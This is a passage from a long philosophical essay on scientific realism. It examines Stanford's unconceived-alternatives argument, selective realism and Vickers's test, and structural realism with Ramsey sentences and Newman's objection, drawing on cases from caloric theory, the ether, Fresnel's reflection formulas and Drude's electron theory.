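and the probability that the truth is something nobody has thought of rises from 10 to 25 per cent. Scientists who had left no room for unknown theories would be certain of the survivor. Eliminating rivals is still useful, but how far it should convince anyone depends on how likely scientists are to have thought of the right answer, and Stanford thinks their record on this is poor.

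This argument avoids some of the replies to Laudan. Present theories may have far more evidence for them than caloric did, but scientists still judge that evidence by comparing the theories they know. Better instruments do not necessarily make anyone better at imagining new theories. The argument requires only rivals that fit the evidence available at the time, and later experiments may well decide between them. Stanford doesn't claim that every theory has rivals that would fit all possible evidence, and Fahrbach notes that Stanford rejects the general argument for that claim.

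Fahrbach suggests that Stanford can largely trust a successful theory to keep making correct predictions of familiar kinds, but doubt its predictions about new kinds of phenomena. That would have been good advice about Carnot's theory, which worked well for small falls in temperature but was wrong about how much heat reaches the condenser.

A realist can reply that far more people are now looking for alternatives. If a lone chemist in 1720 missed the right explanation, it doesn't follow that thousands of well-funded chemists would miss it today. This reply has some force, but the number of scientists matters less if they all consider the same kinds of explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one criticism of Fahrbach's argument is that present research is tied more closely to defending a single theoretical framework than earlier research was.

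Realists can also say that the best evidence for some entities comes from agreement between measurements rather than from eliminating alternatives. Early in the twentieth century, the French physicist Jean Perrin produced precise measurements of the weights and sizes of atoms that agreed with one another, and these helped to persuade scientists who had doubted atoms. Anyone who proposes an alternative to atoms has to explain this agreement, which makes an alternative harder to find but doesn't rule one out. Maxwell also had agreement of this kind, between the speed of light and a speed calculated from electrical measurements, and Einstein's theory preserved it without the ether.

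The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives what is probably the best reply, that the new induction threatens realism only if the unknown theories would differ radically from present ones. A theory nobody has thought of gives us reason to doubt only the claims it would contradict. Relativity contradicted Maxwell's claim that a material substance fills space, but it kept his equations. If a physicist in 1880 had believed the equations and suspended judgement about the substance, Einstein's theory would have overturned much less of what he believed. But he would have needed a way to tell in advance which of Maxwell's claims to trust.

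## Believing only the parts of a theory that produced its success

Selective realists think a theory's success supports only the claims that helped produce it, so a physicist can believe those claims and suspend judgement about the rest. In *Resisting the pessimistic induction*, Psillos calls this strategy *divide et impera*, or divide and rule. If the claims behind the successes of the caloric and ether theories are still part of physics, then these theories, which are Laudan's strongest cases, don't show that false claims can produce success.

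Kitcher drew one version of the distinction in 1993, between working posits and presuppositional posits. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, working posits contribute substantially to a theory's explanations, while presuppositional posits apparently have to exist for those explanations to be true. Fresnel explained the bands around a shadow by adding up small waves, so the waves were working posits. The ether did not appear in the sum, but Fresnel assumed that waves need a medium, so the ether was a presuppositional posit.

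Psillos draws much the same distinction between claims that contribute to a theory's success and idle ones. But Stanford points out that Psillos, unlike Kitcher, thinks the ether was crucial to the success of the wave theories, as the carrier of the waves. Psillos therefore needs "ether" to have referred to the electromagnetic field. If two philosophers with such similar views classify the ether differently, the distinction needs a more exact test.

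### Vickers's test

Suppose that a hypothesis H, together with some other assumptions, entails a correct prediction. Psillos proposed that H contributes indispensably to the prediction if the other assumptions don't entail it by themselves and no other reasonable hypothesis available could replace H in the derivation. A substitute is reasonable if scientists have some independent motive for it and did not invent it to fit the prediction.

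Lyons objects to the part about substitutes. Whether a substitute is available doesn't affect whether scientists used H, and Psillos doesn't say when one must be available. Lyons thinks realists should credit every hypothesis that scientists actually used to derive a prediction. Realists can hardly accept this, because scientists have used many false ones.

In 2017 Vickers replaced the disputed condition with a narrower one. A successful prediction doesn't justify believing a hypothesis whose only role was to entail a weaker claim that would have been enough for the derivation. Suppose a cook believes that a cake contains walnuts, infers that it contains nuts, and predicts that a guest who is allergic to all nuts will fall ill. The guest does fall ill, but the nuts turn out to be hazelnuts. The prediction depended only on the cake containing nuts, so its success didn't justify the cook's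 belief that they were walnuts.

The philosopher Mario Alai defends this version with a form of Occam's razor, which says that anyone who infers a hypothesis because it explains something should assume no more than the explanation requires. The weaker claim follows from H, so anyone who accepts H has already accepted it, and it was available as soon as H was. On Vickers's view, realists can answer a historical counterexample just by showing that the derivation could do without the false claim. They don't have to say which of the theory's other claims deserve belief.

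Taken literally, though, the test rules out every hypothesis. Any hypothesis that helps yield a prediction also entails that if the other assumptions hold, the prediction will come true. In the cook's case, it entails that a guest with a nut allergy who eats the cake will fall ill. That statement is always enough to derive the prediction, but it explains nothing. Realists therefore have to require that the weaker claim explain something, and they have no exact account of what that means. Alai says the new condition avoids this difficulty, but that seems too hopeful. Vickers himself worried that realists might have to keep weakening a hypothesis until only its mathematics was left, though Alai denies that this follows.

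### Whether the speed of sound needs caloric

Laplace's corrected speed of sound is a good case for Vickers's test. Laplace believed that latent caloric reappears when air is compressed, which entails that compressed air gets warmer. The calculation needs nothing else about the fluid, so by this test the claim that heat is a fluid did not contribute to its success.

Psillos (1994), in *A Philosophical Study Of The Transition From The Caloric Theory Of Heat*, reached the same conclusion more generally. He argued that three of the caloric theory's achievements did not depend on heat being a material substance: the laws of calorimetry, the law for gases that expand or contract without exchanging heat, and Carnot's theory of engines. All three are approximately true, and physicists can derive them from modern thermodynamics. He added that the founders of thermodynamics deliberately picked out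 and kept what was true in the caloric theory.

Carnot's theory is a harder case than this suggests. His proof didn't require heat to be a fluid, but it did require the false claim that no heat disappears in the engine. James Thomson's prediction about freezing water requires only that almost no heat disappears, which is true when the fall in temperature is tiny. But weakening the claim in this way doesn't save Carnot's general proof. Clausius had to add a new principle to repair it, so he did more than remove a part the proof didn't need.

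Chang thinks Psillos has the history wrong. In *Preservative Realism and Its Discontents* he argues that beliefs about the properties of material caloric were central to the theory's successes. Laplace, for instance, expected air to warm in a sound wave because he believed in latent caloric. Scientists also used the material picture to defend the air thermometer. According to NYU lecture slides on Chang's work, they reasoned that the particles of a gas attract one another only weakly, so little interferes with the effect of heat, and a gas should expand uniformly as its temperature rises. Chang objects that even if temperature alone determined the volume, equal rises in temperature need not produce equal increases in volume. Despite this flaw in their reasoning, the picture of caloric guided scientists towards a good instrument.

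A realist can answer that the origin of an idea is separate from the evidence for it. If Laplace had thought of the warming in a dream, his calculation would have been just as good. This answer is sufficient for the speed of sound, but it leaves the realist with very little. An experimenter with a flask and a pressure gauge can establish that air gets warmer when compressed, and van Fraassen could believe this without believing in anything unobservable.

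According to *A frame-theoretic analysis of two rival conceptions of heat* (Votsis and Schurz, 2012), Chang argues that whatever survived from the caloric theory concerns only the phenomena, and so doesn't help realists. Votsis and Schurz reply with a case that they say Chang did not discuss, the expansion of heated bodies. Modern physicists attribute the expansion to faster molecules rather than the repulsion of caloric, but in both accounts heating strengthens an unobservable outward push. That goes beyond describing the phenomena, but the expansion was not a novel prediction. Everybody knew that hot things expand, and caloric theorists could have made the fluid self-repelling to explain this. Votsis and Schurz also concede that Black's explanation of latent heat was ad hoc, because he simply supposed that caloric combines with the particles of water in a way that no thermometer can detect.

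The vocabulary makes the continuity hard to judge. Myrvold (2019), in *It would be possible to do a lengthy dialectical number on this*, warns that scientists can keep a word through a radical change of theory, or drop one even though much of the theory survives. He asks what physicists might now be saying about heat if they had kept the word "caloric".

Chang's last objection is that even when a claim has clearly survived, its survival is not a sign of truth. Psillos replies that realists need a further inference. After showing that the productive claims of old theories keep reappearing in new ones, they argue that the best explanation is that those claims are roughly true. But, as Boyd noticed, scientists build new theories to keep the laws of the old ones, so some of the survival that Psillos wants to explain results from deliberate policy.

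### Whether the bright spot needs the ether

Poisson's deduction of the bright spot would work for any quantity that repeats regularly along a ray and can cancel itself. Fresnel's claim that light is a vibration of the ether implies that such a quantity exists, and the deduction uses nothing else about the ether. The test therefore gives the same result as it did for caloric.

Even the weaker claim here is about something unobservable, because it says that light is a periodic process with a wavelength far too small to see. Physicists still believe this, so the bright spot is better evidence for selective realism than the speed of sound is.

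Most nineteenth-century physicists would have rejected the verdict. A physicist can set aside a presuppositional posit only if he can imagine that it is false. Maxwell insisted at the end of his *Treatise on Electricity and Magnetism*, in a passage that Stanford quotes, that energy travelling between two bodies needs a substance to hold it. He could have agreed that the ether's density and stiffness appear nowhere in Poisson's deduction. But he thought that light could not be a wave unless something was waving, so for him believing in the waves included believing in the ether.

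Fresnel's formula for light in moving water is harder for selective realists, because he derived it from assumptions about the ether's density. A selective realist has to look for a weaker claim that is true and would still yield the result, and the obvious candidate is the formula itself. A realist who believes only the formula avoids believing anything false, but gives up Fresnel's explanation of why it holds.

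### Stanford's charge of hindsight

Stanford objects that selective realists use present science to decide both which parts of an old theory were true and which parts were responsible for its success. It is therefore no surprise that the two sets of parts match. He says that criteria for identifying the parts responsible for success are useful only if they are "prospectively applicable", meaning that scientists could have applied them while the theory was still in favour and could apply them to present theories.

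He supports this with cases in which leading scientists misjudged what their own theories needed. Besides Maxwell on the ether, he quotes Lavoisier, who found it "difficult to conceive" of the phenomena of heat without a real, material fluid. Stanford's best example is the biologist August Weismann, who argued in 1892 that the hereditary material must be divided up as an embryo grows, so that each cell ends up with only the part that determines its own character. Weismann thought the cells of a body could not otherwise differ from one another, and he called the conclusion inevitable. Biologists now think nearly all the cells in a body carry the same genes and differ because they use different ones.

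Psillos answers that a historian can find the source of a theory's success without referring to the theory that replaced it. His example is Mercury's orbit, which itself slowly rotates around the sun. In Newton's theory, the pull of the other planets accounts for 531 seconds of arc of this rotation per century. Einstein accepted that figure and could see, before his own theory was finished, that it came from Newton's law of attraction. He therefore required his theory to yield that law as a limiting case.

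The example shows that a scientist can identify an equation that works, but it gives less guidance about which parts of the theory to doubt. Newton's theory treats gravity as a force, which Einstein's does not, and nobody could have foreseen that change by studying how well Newton's law predicts orbits.

Vickers's test avoids some of Stanford's criticism because it depends on what the derivation uses, which anyone can check by going through the steps, and not on what scientists thought indispensable. Maxwell, Lavoisier and Weismann were mistaken about a different question, namely what had to exist. But someone running the test also has to think of the weaker claim, and a scientist who can't conceive of that claim being true by itself is unlikely to look for it.

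### Lyons's counterexamples and miasma

The force of Lyons's list of successful false theories depends on his rule for giving credit. If every hypothesis that scientists used deserves credit, then phlogiston deserves some for Priestley's prediction that inflammable air would turn a calx of lead into metal. Under Vickers's test it deserves none, because the prediction needs only the claim that inflammable air can do to a calx what charcoal does. That claim is true, since both remove oxygen, and it doesn't mention phlogiston.

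Dirac's positron, which also comes from a theory on Lyons's list, is harder to deal with. A selective realist can say that Dirac needed only the claim that every state of the electron has a counterpart with the same mass and the opposite charge, which is weaker than positing a sea of negative-energy electrons. Physicists still accept that weaker claim. But it is so close to the prediction that it hardly explains the prediction, and in 1931 Dirac believed it because of the sea of electrons.

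Critics have also found cases that they think the test cannot handle. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions 2021 work by Dana Tulodziecki, who used the nineteenth-century miasma theory, which held that foul air from decaying matter causes disease, and by Florian Boge, who used cases from nuclear physics and the measurement of mental abilities. Dean Peters objects instead that the test doesn't account for how scientific theories unify. A strong hypothesis may support many predictions, and replacing it with a separate weaker claim for each would lose the connection between them. This objection seems fair for the ether, which physicists believed in partly because one medium served for both light and electricity.

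### Success from two cancelling errors

The test assumes that behind a successful false claim there is a true one that produced the success. *Two Wrongs Make One Right* (Pizzochero 2025) describes a case in which the success seems to have been luck. The case involves a false description of electrons, which exist, rather than a nonexistent entity.

Metals that conduct electricity well also conduct heat well. In the nineteenth century physicists found that the ratio of the two conductivities, divided by the absolute temperature, is nearly the same for all metals, about $2.4 \times 10^{-8}$ in standard units. In 1900 the German physicist Paul Drude explained this by treating the electrons in a metal as a gas of tiny particles that bounce off the atoms. If $\kappa$ is the conductivity for heat, $\sigma$ the conductivity for electricity and $T$ the temperature, his theory gives

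$$\frac{\kappa}{\sigma T} = \frac{m v^2 c}{3 e^2 T}$$

where $m$ and $e$ are the mass and charge of an electron, $v$ is its typical speed and $c$ is its heat capacity. When Drude's assumptions about $v$ and $c$ go into the formula, the result is $1.1 \times 10^{-8}$, which is about half the measured value. He had not used the measured ratio to build the theory, so this was a novel prediction by the looser standard. A slip in his original calculation doubled the figure and made the agreement look better still.

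In 1928 Arnold Sommerfeld applied quantum mechanics to the same problem and got $2.44 \times 10^{-8}$. Sommerfeld's theory shows that Drude's $v^2$ was about a hundred times too small at room temperature and Drude's $c$ about a hundred times too large. The formula multiplies the two, so the errors nearly cancel. If Drude had used the right speed but kept his heat capacity, his prediction would have been about a hundred times too high. Pizzochero concludes that making a false theory truer can make its predictions worse, and that coincidence is sometimes a legitimate explanation of success.

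Vickers's test applies even here. Drude's false values contributed to his success only by entailing a value for the product of $v^2$ and $c$, which was right to within a factor of about two. A selective realist can therefore believe only the value of the product. But this doesn't help the no-miracles argument, because the product came out nearly right by accident. The realist has a stronger case with another part of the success. The number of electrons and the time between their collisions drop out of the ratio because Drude correctly supposed that the same electrons carry both charge and heat.

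Pizzochero warns against drawing broad conclusions from a single case, and he doesn't claim that most success is luck. He considers a realist reply that a student who gets a high mark by cheating doesn't refute the rule that high marks come from understanding. Physicists also had reason to doubt Drude's theory, because metals would take noticeably more heat to warm than they do if electrons had the heat capacity Drude gave them. Testing the parts of a theory separately can expose errors that cancel in its most famous prediction.

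### Whether anyone could have run the test in 1850

Scientists had already largely separated the parts of caloric theory that produced its success from the rest. Lavoisier and Laplace said in 1783 that the nature of heat mattered little for measuring specific heats. Lavoisier's own view is less clear, since he argued for a material fluid but added the words "whatever it is". Cañas (2025), in *Metahistorical reasoning and philosophical disagreement*, argues that ordinary standards of historical accuracy are enough to settle the philosophers' dispute over what Lavoisier and Black said about the materiality of heat. In 1850, Clausius separated the part of Carnot's theory he could keep from the part he had to drop. He did so without knowing the later history of thermodynamics, though he knew from Joule's measurements which claim was doubtful.

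A physicist in 1850 could also have gone through Poisson's deduction and noticed that it used no assumption about what light travels through. He would have learned that the bright spot was no evidence for an elastic solid filling space. But this would not have shown that the ether didn't exist, and he would still have had the argument from the energy of sunlight. The test applies to one derivation at a time, and people often have several reasons for believing in the same thing.

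In other cases nobody could have run the test so early. In 1916 Sommerfeld derived an extremely accurate formula for the fine splitting of hydrogen's spectral lines by assuming electrons move in elliptical orbits. There are no such orbits, and he knew nothing of electron spin, which physicists now consider essential to the splitting. Yet Dirac's quantum theory gave the same formula in 1928. Werner Heisenberg called Sommerfeld's success a miracle, and in 2012 Vickers thought realists almost certainly could not explain it. According to Pizzochero, Vickers changed his mind in 2020, drawing on a mathematical analysis from 1983. He now argues that Sommerfeld's derivation works just as well from more abstract conditions. If he is right, a weaker claim was sufficient, but physicists needed the successor theory and several decades to find it.

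The test also fails to support some things that do exist. Dalton used atoms to explain why elements combine in fixed proportions by weight, but a chemist could calculate the proportions just as well by giving each element a combining weight, without mentioning atoms. A chemist who applied the test to those calculations in 1850 would have suspended judgement about atoms as well as caloric. Psillos admits that evidence for a true claim can be weak at first.

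## Structural realism and the equations that survive

Vickers worried that realists might have to keep weakening a hypothesis until only its mathematics was left. Structural realists think that is roughly the right place to stop. In their view, we can learn from successful theories how unobserved things are related, but not what those things are.

### Poincaré and Worrall

Poincaré gave the classic statement of this view in 1900, five years after Brunetière had accused science of bankruptcy, in an essay that became a chapter of *Science and Hypothesis*. He wrote that an outsider looking at the history of science sees "ruins piled upon ruins" and expects today's theories to collapse too. He thought this scepticism superficial. No theory had seemed more secure than Fresnel's, and although physicists now preferred Maxwell's, Fresnel's equations still predicted optical phenomena as well as ever.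 Poincaré argued that this was because the equations express relations, and the relations are real. Physicists now spoke of electric current where they had once spoken of motion, but he regarded both as mere images of objects that will always be hidden from us.

Poincaré supported this with theories of dispersion, the spreading of white light into colours. Several physicists had started from apparently different assumptions and arrived at the same equations. He said that their theories were all true at once, because the true part of each was the part they shared. He also mentioned Coulomb's electric fluids, which had seemed quaint fifteen years earlier and were now reappearing as electrons. He added that it would be rash to say that belief in electrons would never fall out of favour too.

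Poincaré wrote before relativity, so his essay helps to answer Stanford's complaint that realists identify the durable parts of a theory only in hindsight. He correctly expected physicists to modify Lorentz's theory but not destroy it, and he correctly predicted that no experiment, however exact, would reveal anything but the motion of bodies relative to one another. He was less successful with Newton's law that every action has an equal and opposite reaction. In Lorentz's theory this law fails for matter taken by itself, which Poincaré considered a serious fault but physicists now accept. A torch recoils very slightly as it emits light, and the field carries the balancing momentum until the light hits something, which may take years.

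The philosopher John Worrall revived Poincaré's idea in 1989 because he wanted to accept both the no-miracles argument and the historical evidence against realism. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) reports, he argued that more than correct predictions had survived the change from Fresnel's theory to Maxwell's, but less than Fresnel's full account of the ether. In Worrall's words, "the continuity is one of form or structure, not of content". If structure survives, the long list of abandoned entities is no reason to doubt it. And since the structure goes beyond what anyone has observed, a theory could make good predictions because its structure is correct.

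### One formula from two theories

Worrall's main example is a set of equations that Fresnel derived in the early 1820s for the light that a transparent surface reflects. Suppose that light in air meets glass of refractive index $n$ at an angle $i$ from the perpendicular, and that the light entering the glass travels at an angle $r$, where $\sin i = n \sin r$. Let $I$, $R$ and $X$ be the amplitudes of the incoming, reflected and transmitted waves. If the vibration is parallel to the surface,

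$$\frac{R}{I} = -\frac{\sin(i-r)}{\sin(i+r)}$$

and if it is in the plane that contains the rays,

$$\frac{R}{I} = \frac{\tan(i-r)}{\tan(i+r)}$$

Fresnel derived both formulas from assumptions about the ether. He supposed that the ether doesn't slip at the surface, so that both sides move along it together. For a vibration parallel to the surface, this gives

$$I + R = X$$

He also supposed that energy is conserved. He had already assumed that the ether in glass is $n^2$ times as dense as the ether outside, so a vibration of a given size there has $n^2$ times the energy. But light travels $n$ times more slowly in glass, so it carries energy away only $n$ times as fast. Allowing for the angles of the beams,

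$$(I^2 - R^2)\cos i = nX^2\cos r$$

Dividing this by the no-slip equation gives

$$(I - R)\cos i = nX\cos r$$

Eliminating $X$ and using $\sin i = n\sin r$ then gives the sine formula. The tangent formula follows in the same way, except that the no-slip equation now includes cosine factors because the vibration is at an angle to the surface.

For light that hits the glass straight on, both cosines are 1. If $n$ is 1.5,

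$$\frac{R}{I} = \frac{1 - 1.5}{1 + 1.5} = -0.2$$

The minus sign means the reflected vibration is reversed. Brightness depends on the square of the amplitude, so the surface reflects 4 per cent of the light. At 60 degrees, the two formulas give about 18 per cent for one polarisation and 0.2 per cent for the other.

In Maxwell's theory, light is an electric and a magnetic field at right angles to each other. Lorentz worked out in 1875 what this implies for reflection. The part of each field that lies along the surface must be the same on both sides. If $I$, $R$ and $X$ now stand for the strength of the electric field, the electric condition is $I + R = X$. For the same electric field, the magnetic field of a wave is $n$ times as strong in glass, so the magnetic condition is $(I - R)\cos i = nX\cos r$. Fresnel had obtained the same equation by division. The two theories therefore give the same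 sine formula, and both predict that glass reflects 4 per cent of the light that hits it straight on.

The correspondence extends to individual terms in the derivation. Fresnel's equation for energy contains the density of the ether, which he took to be $n^2$ times as great in glass. Maxwell's theory replaces this density with a measure of how strongly the glass responds to electric force, which is also $n^2$. Fresnel had the correct size and effect for a quantity he misidentified as density.

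Equations rarely survive this completely. Newton's formula for momentum survives only as an approximation for slow bodies. Niels Bohr made such approximate survival a rule for building quantum theory, requiring its results to match those of classical physics for large systems. Worrall's example is therefore unusually favourable to his view.

### Whether anything lies behind the structure

Worrall's paper didn't make clear whether things have unknowable natures or none at all. James Ladyman distinguished the two positions in 1998. Epistemic structural realists hold that objects have natures, but that science tells us only how the objects are related. Ontic structural realists, notably Ladyman and Steven French, hold that structure is all there is, or at least more basic than any object. In the case of light, an epistemic structural realist thinks that something varies as the wave passes and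 that we will never know what it is in itself, while an ontic structural realist thinks there is nothing more to know once physicists have all the relations right.

Poincaré can be read either way. He wrote of real objects that nature hides from us, which suggests the epistemic version. But he also said that questions about them are "not only insoluble, they are illusory and devoid of meaning".

The ontic version draws heavily on quantum mechanics. Two electrons can be in a state in which their spins are certain to be opposite, although neither has a definite spin in any direction. The relation therefore doesn't result from properties each has separately. The two may also share all their other properties, including their position in an atom. Simon Saunders points out that an electron cannot have a spin opposite to its own, so there must be two of them. On his account, the fact that there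 are two electrons depends on the relation, whereas people ordinarily assume that two things must exist before they can be related.

Critics such as Anjan Chakravartty reply that it makes no sense to believe in relations without believing in things that are related. Michael Esfeld and Vincent Lam accept this and defend a moderate version, in which objects exist but all their properties are relations to other objects. Bas van Fraassen objects on different grounds, asking what distinguishes a physical structure from a mathematical one if the world is nothing but structure. Ontic structural realists usually answer that physical structure includes facts about what must happen and what would happen in other circumstances, and that mathematics can describe these facts without being identical to them. For example, Newton's explanation of why the moon always shows us the same face still holds in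 Einstein's theory, as does what it implies about other possible moons.

Ladyman also argues that the epistemic version does little to solve the problem of theory change, because its supporters believe in the same hidden objects as other realists and are only more modest about describing them. That seems right for phlogiston, since declining to describe a substance's nature doesn't help if the substance doesn't exist. But an epistemic structural realist needn't say that phlogiston exists, only that something stands in the relations that chemists discovered.

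### Ramsey sentences

In 1929 the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey described a way to write such claims precisely. Take a theory $\Pi$ with observational terms $O_1$ to $O_n$ and theoretical terms $T_1$ to $T_m$. Replace each theoretical term with a variable and say that something satisfies the result. The theory

$$\Pi(O_1,\ldots,O_n;\,T_1,\ldots,T_m)$$

becomes its Ramsey sentence,

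$$\exists t_1 \ldots \exists t_m\; \Pi(O_1,\ldots,O_n;\,t_1,\ldots,t_m)$$

where $\exists$ means "there is". The Ramsey sentence has the same observable consequences as the theory. It still asserts that there are unobserved things or properties, but it identifies them only by their place in the theory. The philosopher Grover Maxwell used it in the 1960s to defend the view that we know unobservable things only through their structure.

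A fragment of phlogiston theory illustrates the method. Stahl's followers believed that every metal is rich in phlogiston and that no calx is. The Ramsey sentence of this fragment is that there is some property which every metal has and every calx lacks. In symbols, with $M(x)$ for "$x$ is a metal" and $C(x)$ for "$x$ is a calx",

$$\exists t\,\forall x\,\big[(M(x) \rightarrow t(x)) \wedge (C(x) \rightarrow \neg t(x))\big]$$

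where $\forall$ means "for every", $\wedge$ means "and", $\neg$ means "not" and the arrow means "if … then". This sentence is true, since metals are not combined with oxygen and calxes are. A false theory about a substance that doesn't exist can therefore have a true Ramsey sentence, just as structural realists hope.

Unfortunately, the property of being a metal also makes the sentence true, simply because no metal is a calx, which we can know without any chemistry.

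### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman had already found the general form of this problem when he criticized Bertrand Russell, who argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we can infer the structure of the physical world but not its intrinsic character. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), Newman compared such knowledge to what a blind man could learn about a picture from someone's description.

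Newman first defined sameness of structure. Two collections have the same structure if we can pair off their members so that whenever two things in one collection are related, their partners in the other are related too, and vice versa. If we draw a dot for each person in a group and join the dots of any two people who know each other with a line, the drawing has the same structure as the group, although dots don't resemble people and lines don't resemble acquaintance.

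Suppose a physicist says that the world contains three things, and that there is a relation which one of them has to each of the other two and which holds in no other case. A parent and two children would fit this description, and so would a teapot, the moon and the Eiffel Tower. Russell, like most logicians, treated a relation as the set of cases in which it holds, so the pairs (teapot, moon) and (teapot, tower) together form a relation with the structure the physicist described. Three things form nine ordered pairs, and a relation may include or leave out each of them, so there are $2^9 = 512$ relations among any three things. These cover every pattern that a two-place relation on three things can have, so the physicist has told us only that there are three things.

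Newman concluded that if we know only the structure of the world, we know nothing about it except that it exists and, in theory, how many things it contains. In 1985 William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman applied his argument to Ramsey sentences. If a theory is consistent and everything it implies about observable things is true, its Ramsey sentence is automatically true provided the world contains the right number of things. A structural realist who believes only the Ramsey sentence would believe hardly anything that van Fraassen doubts.

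Russell is usually said to have conceded the point in a letter to Newman dated 24 April 1928. Landini (2017), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that a crucial "not" is missing from the text of that letter. Whatever Russell wrote, the objection is serious, and structural realists have answered it in several ways.

An obvious answer is that the list of teapot pairs isn't a real relation, because being on somebody's list, unlike being a parent, makes no difference to what happens in the world. Newman anticipated this answer. *Russell and the Newman Problem Revisited* quotes him as saying that it forces the defence to replace the distinction between real and fictitious relations with "the much less tenable" distinction between important and trivial ones. Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi nevertheless think that realists may require a relation to be natural or causally significant.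 This seems right about the teapot. But calling a relation causal says what kind of relation it is, so the claim is no longer about structure alone.

Melia and Saatsi also suggest keeping some of the theory's vocabulary. A word such as "extended" applies to tables as well as to molecules, so a structural realist need not replace it with a variable when it describes something unobservable. Fresnel's derivation uses many such words, including "speed", "energy", "angle" and "direction". If the structural realist keeps them, the Ramsey sentence is true only if something carries energy through glass at a certain speed, so an arbitrary collection of objects will not satisfy it. Demopoulos objects that the revised Ramsey sentence is still much weaker than the original theory, because it is true whenever suitable relations of any kind exist.

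Worrall and Elie Zahar accept that a Ramsey sentence expresses only a theory's empirical content, but they understand empirical content broadly enough to count believing the sentence as a form of realism. Ladyman and Don Ross say the problem doesn't arise for ontic structural realism, because they deny that a relation is just a set of cases.

Newman accepted claims about structure that specify which relation has the structure. He compared the claim that matter consists of atoms to the claim that the best way to describe the London Underground is to give a plan of each station and then a map on which every station is a dot. In the same way, the best description of matter treats certain groups of events as units. Newman thought that whether matter consists of atoms was a real question about the world, and that the evidence favoured atoms. His objection defeats only the claim that we know nothing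 but structure. Few structural realists need to claim that, but the more knowledge beyond structure they allow, the more their view resembles ordinary realism.

### Caloric and phlogiston

Poincaré thought that Carnot's principle was the most striking example of a relation surviving the theory it came from. Carnot had mixed true relations with false ones, and Clausius had only to separate them, "just as one lops off dead branches". But one of the branches was itself an equation. If $Q_1$ is the heat that leaves the boiler, $Q_2$ the heat that reaches the condenser and $W$ the work, Carnot held that

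$$Q_1 = Q_2$$

and Clausius replaced this with

$$Q_1 = Q_2 + W$$

A structural realist who believed all of Carnot's equations in 1824 would have been wrong, as would someone who believed in caloric. Carnot's equation survives only as an approximation for small falls in temperature.

There is a more ingenious way to rescue it. In an ideal engine, one quantity does pass through unchanged. It is the heat divided by the absolute temperature, which physicists call entropy. An engine that takes in 100 joules at 373 K and gives out about 73.2 joules at 273 K takes in and gives out the same entropy:

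$$\frac{100}{373} \approx \frac{73.2}{273} \approx 0.268 \text{ joules per kelvin}$$

Multiplying 0.268 by the fall of 100 degrees gives the work, 26.8 joules. This calculation matches Carnot's waterfall analogy, in which the amount that falls is multiplied by the height. If "caloric" in his theory of engines means entropy, his equation is true.

But Carnot also used "caloric" to mean the heat that a calorimeter measures, and no engine conserves that. Entropy isn't conserved either, because friction creates it. Someone who already knows modern thermodynamics and looks for a quantity that makes an old equation true has a milder form of the freedom that Newman complained about. The match between caloric and entropy is too close to be an accident, but nobody in 1824 could have used it to decide which of Carnot's equations to believe.

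Poincaré also noticed that by treating heat and electricity as separate substances, physicists had hidden the connections between them. He wrote that a theory must not only avoid asserting false relations, "it must not conceal true relations". Caloric theory, for example, had no place for the fixed rate at which work turns into heat, which Joule later measured. A list of the theory's surviving equations would not reveal this omission, because equations can be correct and still leave out an important relation.

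Phlogiston is a different kind of test because Stahl's theory had almost no equations. Gerhard Schurz and Ladyman, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, still find preserved structure. Stahl's followers and Lavoisier agreed that burning, breathing and the calcination of metals are processes of the same kind, and that smelting is the reverse. Chemists could also reinterpret the old affinity tables in Lavoisier's terms. In 2009 Schurz proved that, under certain conditions, successive theories that share empirical content must also share some theoretical content.

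These relations go somewhat beyond observation. A person can watch a candle burn and a nail rust but cannot see that the two are the same kind of process, as phlogiston chemists correctly believed. But they had another relation backwards. Stahl thought the metal was a compound containing the calx, while Lavoisier thought the calx was a compound containing the metal. Which substance contains the other is clearly a question of structure, and weighing the substances settled it against phlogiston. Schurz and Ladyman have shown that some structure survived, but a chemist in 1770 could not have known that the classification of processes would last and the account of composition would not.

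Stanford and Chakravartty make the same complaint about physics, where theorists discard mathematical structure as well as entities. Ladyman replies that structural realists claim only that well-confirmed relations among phenomena survive, not that all structure does. He adds that structural realism is therefore not an attempt to pick out the lasting parts of a theory in advance. This makes the view much easier to defend, and also brings it close to van Fraassen's. The remaining difference is that Ladyman thinks these relations hold by a kind of necessity, so they cover what would happen as well as what does happen.

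### Structure and nature

Stathis Psillos objects that structural realism depends on a distinction nobody can draw, because "the nature and the structure of a physical entity form a continuum". Physicists say, for example, that a body's mass determines how hard it is to accelerate and how strongly it attracts other bodies. They have no separate account of what mass is, and it is hard to see what one would add. If we learn what a property is from the laws in which it appears, then someone who knows the laws knows something about its nature. David Papineau concludes that restricting belief to structure is "in fact no restriction at all".

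Fresnel's formula illustrates Psillos's point. Somebody who believed the equation $R/I = -0.2$ without knowing what its letters stand for could not predict the brightness of a reflection. To get the prediction of 4 per cent, a physicist has to know that $R$ and $I$ measure the size of something that reverses direction and that the energy depends on the square of that size.

Stemeroff (2022) adds that keeping an equation matters to realists only if it shows that the old and new theories represent the same reality. Otherwise, as Psillos had said, scientists may keep equations just out of convenience, a habit Boyd had already noticed.

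Psillos is right that there is no sharp boundary between structure and nature, but the two can still differ. Maxwell's estimate of the ether's density and his claim that light's energy is proportional to the square of its amplitude both describe the nature of light, in a broad sense. Only the claim about energy was needed to predict anything, and it is the one that has survived. A realist can believe that claim and doubt the density estimate without a general theory of where structure ends.

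Saatsi gives much the same reason for thinking that realists can claim more than structure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued in 2005 that a theory can be approximately right about the causal roles it describes even if its central terms don't refer. The derivation of the sine formula supports him. Fresnel was right that light is a transverse vibration of something, that the vibration's component along the surface is the same on both sides, and that the surface neither creates nor destroys energy. These are physical claims that go beyond structure. They could have been true of an ether, and they are true of electric and magnetic fields. They explain why Fresnel's formula works, whereas saying that its structure is correct comes close to repeating that it works.

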